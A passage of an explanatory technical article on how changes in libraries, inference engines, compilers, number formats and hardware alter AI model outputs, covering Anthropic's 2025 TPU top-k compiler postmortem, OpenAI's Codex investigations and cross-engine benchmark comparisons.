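# Dependency and supply-chain changes in AI systems: how libraries, hosted APIs, firmware and accelerators alter behaviour

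## What an AI system depends on, and how a change reaches its output

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a program loads the weights and a chip does the arithmetic. People who had no part in training the model usually write much of the program and make the chip. A dependency is any software, hardware or remote service that an AI system needs in order to run and that someone else may change. The people and companies who write, package and ship dependencies form the system's supply chain.

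A change anywhere in an AI system's dependency chain can alter its output or open it to attack, even when the weights stay the same. Researchers usually write a model's behaviour as π_θ, where θ stands for the weights, which leaves out the program that runs them. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, add a superscript K for that program, because two programs with the same θ return slightly different probabilities for the next piece of text.

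### One request through the stack

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chat assistant whether she may return an opened kettle. The shop is the operator, the party that runs the system for its users. Its application adds standing instructions and earlier messages to her question, and a client library sends everything to the server that runs the model. There, a chat template adds markers that separate her words from the assistant's, and a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are numbered pieces a few letters long.

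Her request then goes to the inference engine, a program such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp that loads the weights and generates output from them. The engine groups her request with others into a batch and runs the model once for every token of the reply. It passes the operations of each run to a framework such as PyTorch or JAX. A compiler translates operations into instructions for one type of chip, and numerical libraries supply ready-made kernels, small routines that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The operations run on an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a GPU or Google's TPU. The operating system controls the chip through a driver, and the chip also has its own internal software, called firmware. Each run produces raw scores, or logits, one for each possible next token. The engine picks a token, adds it to the text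 and starts the next run.

If the shop runs an openly published model itself, on rented machines, the arrangement looks roughly like this:

| Layer | Who updates it | Does the shop hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The shop's own developers | Yes, they make the change |
| Client library | A model provider or an open-source project | Through release notes, if someone reads them |
| Tokenizer and chat template | The model's publisher; engine developers may add their own rules | Through the change history of the model's files |
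| Inference engine | An open-source project | Through release notes |
| Framework | The PyTorch project; Google for JAX | Often it arrives with an engine upgrade |
| Compiler | Chip makers and framework developers | Often it arrives with the framework |
| Numerical libraries | Mostly the chip's maker | Through the notes for the maker's toolkit |
| Driver | The chip's maker writes it; the machine's administrator installs it | Not always, if the cloud company administers the machine |
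| Operating system | Its publisher, or the cloud company | Security updates often install themselves |
| Firmware | The maker of the chip or server | Seldom on rented machines |
| Accelerator | The cloud company, when it replaces hardware | The name of the machine type may be the only sign |

If the shop instead buys answers from a provider, the provider controls everything below the client library and may change it without notice. Sometimes nobody updates a layer. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 inference engines in January 2026, of which 44 had gone six months without a change to their main code.

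Even a careful reading of release notes reveals little about how an update will change numerical results. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), a page of PyTorch's documentation, the framework does not guarantee completely reproducible results across releases, individual commits or platforms. NVIDIA took a similar position on cuBLAS, its matrix multiplication library. In an old forum thread, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a user wanted a warning at the top of the release notes, then checked the manual again and found one there. NVIDIA guaranteed bit-identical results within one version of the toolkit on GPUs of the same architecture and size, but not across versions.

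### Four routes to a different output

A change in a dependency acts by different rounding, by a changed default or input format, by a fault, or by malicious code.

Defaults and formats are the easiest to overlook, because every component works as intended. Pape and colleagues gave several engines the same weights and prompts. One engine, Ollama, added an extra start-of-text token to the beginning of each prompt, despite a setting that should have prevented it, and applied a penalty of 1.1 to repeated words. Removing the token raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 8.34 percentage points. Switching off the penalty raised another model's score by 11.67 points. An operator who knows about such a setting can correct it quickly.

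A fault occurs when a component computes something its designers did not intend. For example, a compiler may translate an operation wrongly, or a bit in memory may flip. Faults range from obvious crashes to wrong numbers that look correct.

Malicious code can do harm even when there is no error anywhere in the system. A package generally runs with the permissions of the application that loads it, so an attacker who adds code to the package can read passwords, copy customers' messages or rewrite replies. The attacker may also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose.

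Unlike the other three, rounding can change the output without anyone having made a mistake or a decision about it. Seeing how rounding can matter takes some arithmetic.

### Number formats and the order of addition

Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the digits. The number of mantissa bits determines the gap between neighbouring numbers, and this gap doubles each time the numbers pass a power of two.

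| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap between 16 and 32 | Gap between 256 and 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0000019 | 0.00003 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0.125 | 2 |

fp16 and bf16 both use half the memory of fp32. bf16 keeps fp32's range but has fewer digits of precision than fp16, so its rounding errors are about eight times as large.

In bf16, then, the number after 256 is 258. Add 1 to 256 and the exact result, 257, falls halfway between them; the standard rule for halves picks 256. So

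(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

The same three numbers give different sums, and with more numbers there are more possible totals. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which shuffling and summing eight numbers 10,000 times gave 102 different totals, even in a format with far more digits than any of these.

A language model adds long lists of products for every token. To save time, a kernel splits each list among the chip's cores and then adds up the partial sums. Where it splits the list depends on the kernel, and the choice of kernel depends on the library version, the chip and often the batch size. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on the other requests in its batch. Good kernels reduce the resulting rounding differences by keeping intermediate sums in fp32 and rounding once at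 the end. Wu and Xu compared two implementations of attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. In fp32, both produced the same next token on all 500 prompts. In bf16, where one of them rounded halfway through, the next token differed on 40 prompts.

Thinking Machines Lab reports that in ordinary text generation, the same kernels with the same inputs on the same machine give the same bits every time, so it rejects the explanation that outputs vary because cores finish in a random order. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that a small model in bf16 repeated its own output exactly but often differed from the same model in fp16. An operator can therefore run a prompt a hundred times, get the same answer each time, and still get a different one after an update.

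Developers can force one order of addition. NVIDIA offers a setting for sums that gives identical results on different GPUs, but it takes 20 to 30% longer on large problems. It also doesn't cover the many other operations a model needs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes existing batch-invariant kernels as still dependent on the type of GPU.

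### From a near tie to a different answer

With greedy decoding, most rounding differences disappear at the last step because the engine always takes the highest-scoring token, and normal rounding cannot overturn a lead of several points. Let γ be the gap between the top two logits, and let ε be the list of changes that a new program makes to all the logits. Wu and Xu prove that the chosen token cannot change if the largest entry of ε minus the smallest is less than γ.

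Rounding can change which token is chosen when two logits are nearly equal. Suppose two candidate tokens have logits of 18.28 and 18.30. The nearest values available in bf16 are 18.25 and 18.375, so both logits round to 18.25, and the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. PyTorch picks the token with the lower vocabulary index. Pape and colleagues found that the engine LMDeploy picked whichever token its parallel search happened to return. In fp16, the two logits would round to different values and the second token would be chosen.

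Such ties are common enough to matter. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) ran the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B in bf16 on a single GPU and compared several ways of scheduling the same computation, such as adding padding to the prompt or checking several guessed tokens at once. Exact ties made up 1.5% of all positions in the text and 39.2% of the positions where two runs first diverged. Runs never diverged where the gap between the top two logits exceeded 0.375. Wu and Xu saw the same pattern on a larger model. With the standard fp16 and bf16 programs, every changed token came from one of 39 prompts with a gap below 0.25, and no tokens changed for the other 461 prompts.

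One changed token then alters the text that follows, because the model computes each new token from everything before it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs on the same question. In the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The sentences differ from that word on, and nothing in the process makes them converge again.

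Longer answers are more likely to change. Suppose, for illustration, that each token has an independent 0.1% chance of changing. A 1,000-token answer then stays the same with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so about 63% of such answers differ somewhere. For 100-token answers, the figure is about 10%.

Real token changes are not independent of one another. Khan and R measured about 7 changed tokens per 1,000 on mathematics prompts when the engine checked guessed tokens together. By the formula, that rate should change 59% of 128-token answers. On a separate set of mathematics prompts, 41% differed, presumably because near ties cluster in certain prompts. On multiple-choice science questions, 73 to 82% differed. The number format matters more than any of this. Yuan and colleagues ran one reasoning model on the mathematics test MATH500 under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch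 size. Over 90% of the answers diverged in bf16, against 2.2% in fp32. But fp32 doubles memory use and running time, which makes it impractical for many services.

### Wording, accuracy and safety behaviour

"The output changed" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

By far the most common change is in wording. Khan and R examined 192 pairs of differing outputs to multiple-choice questions in which both versions named an option, and the option had changed in only 2. The sample and the model are both small, but the result should temper any alarm at a figure like 60% of texts altered. The old wording is not the correct one either. When Khan and R compared their bf16 runs with an fp32 run, the bf16 reference run differed from fp32 at 34 of 5,380 positions, while the variant that checked guesses together differed at 24.

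Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, can stay the same while individual answers change. When Pape and colleagues switched off single optimisations in several engines, the score sometimes did not change even though the engine got different questions right. On small tests, a few changed answers can shift accuracy a lot. AIME 2024 has only 30 competition problems, so each answer is worth more than 3 percentage points. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with 1 point for the same model on MATH500.

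Safety behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request, depends on the particular prompt, so an average over ordinary questions is a poor measure of it. When a model is nearly undecided between refusing and complying, rounding can change the outcome. Direct evidence of this is limited. Pape and colleagues found that the success rate of prompts written to get past refusals varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines for one 7-billion-parameter model, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted them in every engine. Some of those engines also added the hidden start token, so rounding may account for only part of the spread. Whatever the cause, an operator who changes engines cannot rely on a safety test passed on the old one.

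### Versions, lockfiles and hashes

The basic defence against unnoticed change is to hold each dependency fixed and record which version was used. Maintainers label each release of a package with a version number, usually three numbers, as in 2.8.0. By a common convention, they raise the last number for repairs, the middle number for new features, and the first number for changes that break older programs. The convention covers only how other programs call the package, so a repair release can leave every call unchanged but add numbers in a different order, which can change the results.

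Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version, and ideally to one exact file. A hash identifies the file: it is a short value computed from the contents, and it changes if a single bit of them changes. A lockfile lists every package in an installation in this way. Here is one line from a developer's own list, followed by three from the lockfile (the hashes are invented and cut short):

```
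vllm>=0.10                             version 0.10 or anything newer
vllm==0.10.2   --hash=sha256:3f9a...   one version, one file
torch==2.8.0   --hash=sha256:c17e...   here because vllm needs it
sympy==1.14.0  --hash=sha256:88d0...   here because torch needs it
```

With only the first line, two installations made a month apart can contain different engines even though nobody edited anything. The last two lines are transitive dependencies, which are the dependencies of a dependency. The installation includes sympy, a package for symbolic mathematics, even though the developer never asked for it and may not know it is there.

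A matching hash proves that a file is unchanged, but not that it is harmless. If the file already held malicious code when the developer made the lockfile, the lockfile preserves that code. Pinning prevents silent changes, but it also keeps out security fixes until someone updates the pin, which people tend to put off. Many developers never pin versions at all. Pape and colleagues found a dependency list or similar file in 3,860 of 6,098 GitHub repositories that accompanied research papers using locally run models, and even those files may not specify exact versions.

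A Python lockfile also doesn't cover the GPU or its driver. NVIDIA packages its CUDA 12.8 toolkit with Linux driver 570.26 or later, but the minimum for the whole 12.x series is 525.60.13, so two machines with identical lockfiles can run quite different drivers. In *EigenAI*, a company's description of its own service, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) present a scheme that specifies much more. Each request includes the hash of a container (a bundle of the program with its libraries), the GPU architecture, the driver and toolkit versions, the rule for choosing tokens and the random seed. Anyone who disputes an answer can have it recomputed and compared byte for byte. The scheme works only if reruns are identical under those conditions, which the company achieves by using its own kernels and a single GPU architecture per request. Other operators can at least record the same details in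 a log or in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components. A customer who reaches a model through a provider's endpoint, the address at which the provider serves it, can pin the client library but must rely on what the provider reports about the rest.

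## A compiler fault in Claude's service, August and September 2025

Providers seldom tell customers what has changed behind an endpoint, but Anthropic did so on 17 September 2025, after weeks of complaints that its Claude models had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. Two were Anthropic's own mistakes, and the third, which Anthropic described in enough detail to follow step by step, involved a defect in XLA:TPU, the compiler for Google's TPUs.

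Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic aims for the same quality on all of them, so its engineers have to check every infrastructure change on every platform.

### Three faults at once

| Fault | Dates on Anthropic's own API | Models | Share of requests | Where the mistake lay |
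|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August to 4 September, when the fix began to roll out | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Anthropic's request routing |
| Corrupted output | 25 to 28 August for Opus; until 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Unknown | Anthropic's settings for its TPU servers |
| Wrong top-k results | 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5; until 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Unknown | The XLA:TPU compiler, after a change in Anthropic's code |

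From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests there. The share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On Bedrock it never exceeded 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it was less than one request in 250,000. Anthropic does not explain why short requests got worse answers on these servers.

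The percentages understate what some people experienced. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that the server that answered a request usually received the follow-ups too. Some users could therefore have a whole conversation with the wrong server while others noticed nothing.

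The corrupted output began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the text. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The software blogger Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic, in its first notice, attributed the problem to a rollout of its inference stack and said it had lasted 56.5 hours for Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4 produced corrupted text until 2 September.

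The model names stayed the same throughout. Willison recalled Anthropic's earlier assurances that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. The postmortem does not contradict these assurances, but they apply only to weights and so cover none of the three faults.

### Picking from a long list

The compiler fault occurred in the last step of generation, where the software picks a token. Claude normally draws at random from the likely tokens rather than always taking the most probable one, and top-p sampling determines which tokens are in the draw. Starting with the most probable token, the sampler adds up the probabilities until the total reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 for Claude, and excludes the remaining tokens.

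If the shop's assistant has written "You can return it within 30", the model might give "days" a probability of 90%, "calendar" 7% and "working" 2.5%, with thousands of other tokens sharing the last 0.5%. With a threshold of 0.99, the running total goes from 90% to 97% to 99.5% and stops there. Only those three tokens can be chosen, which rules out the nonsense in the tail.

To do this, the sampler needs the tokens sorted by probability, but accelerators are bad at sorting because most of their capacity is in units that multiply matrices. Claude's models are also too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread across many chips. A common shortcut is top-k selection, which finds only the k largest values, but even that can be slow. In *Faster Approx. Top-K*, Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025) timed an exact top-k inside Google's Gemma 2 9B model. On a TPU v5e chip, selecting the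 largest 2% of a layer's internal values took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced them.

Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, gave up exactness for speed. Their algorithm, which they wrote at Google, deals the values into L buckets, keeps only the largest value in each bucket, sorts those few survivors and returns the top K. It makes a mistake when two of the true top K land in the same bucket, because one of them then drops out. A given top value has its bucket to itself if the other K − 1 all land elsewhere, so the expected share of top values found, called the recall, is at least

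((L − 1) / L)^(K − 1)

For a target recall r, this requires about (K − 1) / (1 − r) buckets. In JAX, whose programs XLA compiles, the function is called approx_max_k, and its documented default target is 0.95. Finding the top 40 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 at that target takes about 780 buckets, so the chip sorts 780 numbers instead of 100,000. Samaga and colleagues later proved that about half as many buckets are enough, since the larger of two colliding values survives.

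By design, though, the algorithm never loses the largest value, because that value is the maximum of whichever bucket it falls into. It can lose only smaller values, which matters little for a sampler because hardly any reply changes if, say, the 31st most likely token goes missing. When the most probable token disappears, something other than the approximation has gone wrong.

### The token that disappeared

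In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero (greedy decoding). Engineers added a workaround for that case. They did not find the cause until August 2025, and it was unrelated to the buckets.

Claude's models compute next-token probabilities in bf16. The TPU's vector unit, which handles most work other than matrix multiplication, natively uses fp32. The XLA compiler can therefore speed up a program by running some bf16 operations in fp32, if the flag xla_allow_excess_precision is on. In an older copy of the source code, Google describes the flag as letting XLA raise the output precision of floating-point operations, and turns it on by default.

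Extra precision can cause errors when two operations need to agree on the same number and only one of them has the extra digits, though it is usually harmless for a single number. In a simplified case with invented figures, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4515, and the nearest value in bf16 is about 0.4512. One operation finds the highest probability in fp32 and returns 0.4515. A second operation keeps every token whose stored bf16 value is at least that high. The most probable token's stored value is 0.4512, so the second operation drops it and the sampler continues without it.

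Anthropic's engineers reduced the problem to a short test program, which they added to their code on 11 August 2025. They concluded that XLA was behaving as its developers intended. In this first part of the incident, the mistake was in code that relied on two operations rounding the same way, not in XLA. A team writing code in bf16 could easily overlook the XLA default involved.

### The rewrite that exposed a second fault

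After finding the cause, Anthropic rewrote its sampling code to remove the mismatch and to better handle probabilities near the top-p threshold. The rewrite also removed the December workaround, which seemed no longer necessary. The workaround had been masking a defect in the approximate top-k operation. Without it, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

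In the kettle example, suppose "days" vanishes. The remaining tokens, which had 10% of the probability, now share all of it. If the sampler adds up the original probabilities, the total never reaches 0.99, so it cuts nothing off. "Calendar" then has a 70% chance, "working" has 25%, and the tail that top-p should have removed has 5%. The reply most likely continues "30 calendar days", and the customer sees nothing odd. The error could matter more in code, where the missing token might be a closing bracket.

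The fault was hard to diagnose because it was intermittent. It depended on batch size, which varies with how many other people are using the service, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. It also changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and with whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. This is probably because XLA merges neighbouring operations into a single kernel, so adding a line to inspect a value may cause the compiler to produce different code. Anthropic confirmed the fault with a small program, sent to the XLA:TPU engineers, that gave correct results on CPUs and wrong ones on TPUs.

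Anthropic dates the rewrite's deployment to 25 August in its summary of the fault and to 26 August in its detailed account. The later date is more likely. The postmortem's timeline places the deployments that caused the last two faults "on August 25 and 26", and the one on the 25th caused the output corruption. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log Anthropic kept at the time, also dates the start of the fault to 26 August. On 9 September the log listed Sonnet 4 among the affected models, but the postmortem reports that engineers could never reproduce the fault in that model and rolled it back as a precaution.

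Anthropic calls the defect latent, meaning it was already in the compiler before anyone ran into it. Nothing in the account suggests that a compiler update triggered it. Anthropic changed its own code, and the new code took a path through the compiler that the old code had avoided. Pinning the compiler version would not have helped, since the lockfiles from before and after the deployment presumably listed the same version of XLA.

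Roune, who led the software work for Google's TPU v3, considers XLA's test suite the most comprehensive of any machine-learning compiler. He attributes this fault to insufficient testing of approximate top-k because it was a new operation, although Google's researchers had published the algorithm three years earlier. He ranks intermittent wrong results as the worst kind of bug, because such a bug can pass every test before release and then go unnoticed for months. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) described a workflow for finding compiler bugs. Days later, Lebar estimated that a new Claude model had cut the cost of finding each serious bug to perhaps a fifth, with very large error bars.

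### Why it took a month

Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month and had fixes or rollbacks in place for all three faults by 12 September. It had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers, and canary releases (which give a change to a small group of users first), but none of these isolated the cause.

The routing error would at first have been hard to detect with a benchmark. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The score then varies by about 1.8 percentage points from run to run (one standard deviation). If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers and the model fails all of them, the average score drops by 0.64 points, which nobody would notice amid that variation. By 31 August the effect could have been large enough to measure, but only in a test that went through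 the same load balancer as customers' requests, and Anthropic was not running its evaluations continuously on the production system.

The two TPU faults posed a different difficulty because benchmarks could miss errors that a reader would notice at once, such as a stray Thai word. Anthropic observes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model can write one wrong word in the middle of a solution and still reach the right answer, and a benchmark usually marks only the answer.

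Anthropic does not explain why the canary releases missed these faults. It seems clear that they missed the routing error because the change that made it serious came more than three weeks after the change that introduced it, and looked unrelated. They may have missed the compiler fault because a small group of users did not produce the batch sizes that triggered it.

That left the users' reports, but symptoms differed by model and platform, and many people saw no problem. Complaints spiked on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change. Such changes are routine, so Anthropic did not connect the two at first.

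Privacy controls slowed the work further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may look at customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. To reproduce a fault that depends on the batch and the machine, an engineer wants the exact request and output, and for most failures nobody at Anthropic could look them up. Customers have good reason to want that restriction, but it means that a user who reports a bad reply supplies evidence the provider may have no other way of getting. Reports of trouble with Opus 3 led to the last rollback on 12 September.

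### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with exact top-k and moved some other operations to fp32, accepting a minor loss of efficiency. It had used the approximation for speed, but during the investigation its engineers found that exact top-k no longer carried the heavy performance penalty it once had. Meanwhile, the XLA:TPU team worked with them on the compiler.

The repair also altered Claude's output. Anthropic warns that exact top-k may include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, and that a few customers might benefit from retuning their top-p setting. Those customers had to learn this from a footnote because the model's name did not indicate the change.

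Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before it deploys a change. It also developed evaluations that distinguish working implementations from broken ones more reliably. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously in production and to build better tools for following up on user reports.

Critics thought this put the effort in the wrong place. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the software engineer Mike Hearn remarks on the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a single function. He has a point, since checking that the k largest values include the largest one takes a line of code and doesn't require a language model. But a check at one batch size would probably have passed, so the test would have had to try many sizes and configurations. Theorem Labs claims in a post that its own testing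 technique would have caught the fault from the operation's specification alone, with testing effort that grows only with the logarithm of a bug's rarity. This claim deserves some caution because the company is promoting its method and demonstrated it on a known bug.

### Later investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, after it launched the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that engineers found several small causes, including hardware, but no single large one. Evaluations on each type of machine showed slightly worse performance on some older equipment, and a statistical model of how many users came back each hour partly supported this result. OpenAI removed the machines but did not publish the size of the effect or its mechanism.

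Another cause was a bug in OpenAI's constrained sampling, which limits the model to tokens that fit a required format. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions and made the model switch languages mid-sentence, and one English answer about a program ended in Korean. Claude's users saw a similar symptom in August from a different cause, so engineers can infer little about the source of a fault from a stray foreign phrase. Codex's practice of summarising long conversations to save space also contributed, because repeated summaries made its work less accurate.

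OpenAI addressed one of Anthropic's difficulties by expanding the command with which users report a bad session, so that engineers could trace the session to the exact hardware that had run it. It also moved its employees to the same setup as its customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a service on or off. The investigation still missed a problem caused by a security change in the Codex client, first released on 1 October 2025. According to Fitch (2026), in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the change altered the environment variables (settings that programs inherit) of the programs that Codex started, and some of them fell back to other behaviour without any obvious error message. It affected only release builds and certain users' setups. OpenAI had run evaluations on every client version from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first affected one, and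 saw no drop in quality. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026.

Anthropic's next investigation, in April 2026, concerned Claude Code. Here the company quickly ruled out its API and the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce waiting times. Users objected, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
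- On 26 March, it released code that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its own edits. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Removing the instruction in tests showed that it had cost 3% on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

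All three changes were dependency faults for a company that had built its work on Claude Code, though not for Anthropic, because Anthropic had changed something that the company relied on and could not see into. InfoQ (2026) reports that one customer, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away. Few customers keep records on that scale, and most would need outside monitoring of endpoints to notice such a shift. Anthropic's own checks had missed all three changes, partly because many of its staff were using different builds from the public one. OpenAI had moved its employees to the public setup six months earlier to avoid this problem.

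## The same weights in different inference engines

With an openly published model, anyone can change the inference engine and keep the weights fixed, which customers of a hosted service cannot do. Pape and colleagues ran the same weights and questions through vLLM, SGLang, LMDeploy, llama.cpp and Ollama, and compared the answers with those from transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models through ordinary PyTorch operations. Few operators would use transformers just to avoid a small discrepancy, because it is slow. Qwen3 30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, generated 12 tokens a second on transformers and 137 on SGLang.

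### Six programs, five models

All six programs ran in the same container on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The researchers kept the weights in fp16, used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time, which excludes batching effects. They applied each model's chat template themselves so that prompt formatting would not vary between engines. Two of the five models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and Qwen3 Thinking 30B, are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions).

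The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 3.19 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 5.14 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 5.71 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 5.71 | 1.37 |

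These gaps represent very different numbers of questions. The 16.60-point gap on GSM8K is 219 of 1,319 questions, while the 5.30-point gap for Qwen3 30B on GPQA is only about ten of 198.

Each score is an average over twelve random seeds, but under greedy decoding most combinations of model and engine scored exactly the same all twelve times. vLLM was sometimes an exception. With Qwen3 Thinking 30B on GPQA, its score varied by ±2.56 points between runs of identical requests.

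No engine scored highest on all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The reference engine had the best average rank but was the sole leader in only 7 of them, and vLLM has the best average rank if GSM8K is left out. The order of the models was more stable, matching the order on transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy, where Qwen3 4B lost to the distilled DeepSeek model by one question after beating it by five on transformers. When the researchers later changed how LMDeploy breaks ties, Qwen3 4B was ahead again.

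### Gains and losses that cancel

Answers change more often than scores do because gains and losses offset each other in a score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a single-author book of measurements, Verma (2026) ran 1,000 GSM8K questions through Qwen3-8B in vLLM with prefix caching on and off. Prefix caching stores the engine's computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that start the same way. Switching it on changed the text of 46.9% of the answers. About 1.5% of the questions went from right to wrong and about 1.4% from wrong to right, so accuracy moved by 0.1 percentage points.

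Pape and colleagues count a disagreement whenever an engine's final answer differs from the reference's, even if both are wrong. With the distilled DeepSeek model on GSM8K, Ollama disagreed with transformers on 361 questions (27.37%) and answered 219 fewer correctly. So at least 219 answers changed from right to wrong, and at most 71 changed from wrong to right.

Gains and losses nearly balance in Verma's test, as one would expect if rounding tips near ties in either direction, but in Ollama's case losses outnumber gains by at least three to one, which suggests a cause that makes answers worse.

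### Defaults behind the largest gaps

The causes in Ollama were an extra start-of-text token and the repetition penalty. The chat template had already put a start token in the prompt, so the model received two. Qwen3 4B did not have this problem because its template uses no start token. LMDeploy also added a second start token for the distilled DeepSeek model, and removing it raised the GSM8K score by 4.70 points.

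A repetition penalty of 1.1 usually divides a recent token's logit by 1.1 if the logit is positive. Suppose a solution has reached "so she has", the right continuation is 48, and 48 appeared two lines earlier. The penalty lowers the logit for 48 from 20 to 18.2, so another number with a logit of 19 replaces it. The penalty prevents tedious repetition in conversation, but it can cause errors in mathematics because solutions have to repeat numbers.

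Together, these defaults account for nearly all of the large GSM8K gaps. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.30% on Ollama and 84.23% on transformers. Removing Ollama's extra token added 8.34 points, and switching off its penalty added 1.67. If the two gains add up, Ollama would reach 84.31%. For the distilled DeepSeek model, the separate gains of 7.35 and 11.67 points sum to more than the whole gap, so they must overlap. With LMDeploy's extra token removed, every program except Ollama scored that model between 78.24% and 78.47%, a difference of three questions. The headline gap of 16.6 points therefore comes mostly from two settings in Ollama.

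Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, found the same penalty in a later version of Ollama. They compared five frameworks on a consumer GPU, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and six benchmarks. One framework, LangChain, is a library for building applications around a model. It called the same model object as their reference, but under greedy decoding 16 of its 33 scores differed significantly from the reference's. They attribute this to the way LangChain handles prompts, so a library above the engine can also change results.

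The frameworks also have different default limits on answer length. vLLM allows 16 new tokens, transformers allows 20 and Ollama sets no limit. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B scored 93.18% on GSM8K with a limit of 1,024 tokens but 1.36% with a limit of 16, because nearly every answer stopped before it reached a number. A score of 1% would make an evaluator suspicious, but a penalty that lowered the score by a few points probably would not.

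Masoudian and colleagues may have missed such a penalty. Under greedy decoding, vLLM matched their reference almost exactly on Llama and Gemma but differed on 10 of 11 measures for Qwen2.5. They attribute the difference to vLLM's kernels, but a mismatch in the defaults they list could be a simpler explanation. The reference reads a repetition penalty of 1.1 from Qwen2.5's configuration file, while vLLM was using 1.0. Both programs used 1.0 for the other two models. The researchers report fixing the temperature, seed and length for the greedy runs but don't mention a penalty. In another set of runs, they set the penalty to 1.1 everywhere, and the average divergence for Qwen2.5 on factual benchmarks fell from 0.017 to 0.007 (on a scale from 0 to 1), even though those runs also added random sampling.

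This affects one of their main results, the estimate that about 39% of the variation between frameworks under default settings is structural, meaning that it remains when the generation settings match. If the greedy runs had different penalties, part of that 39% comes from the penalty setting.

### Differences that come from the arithmetic

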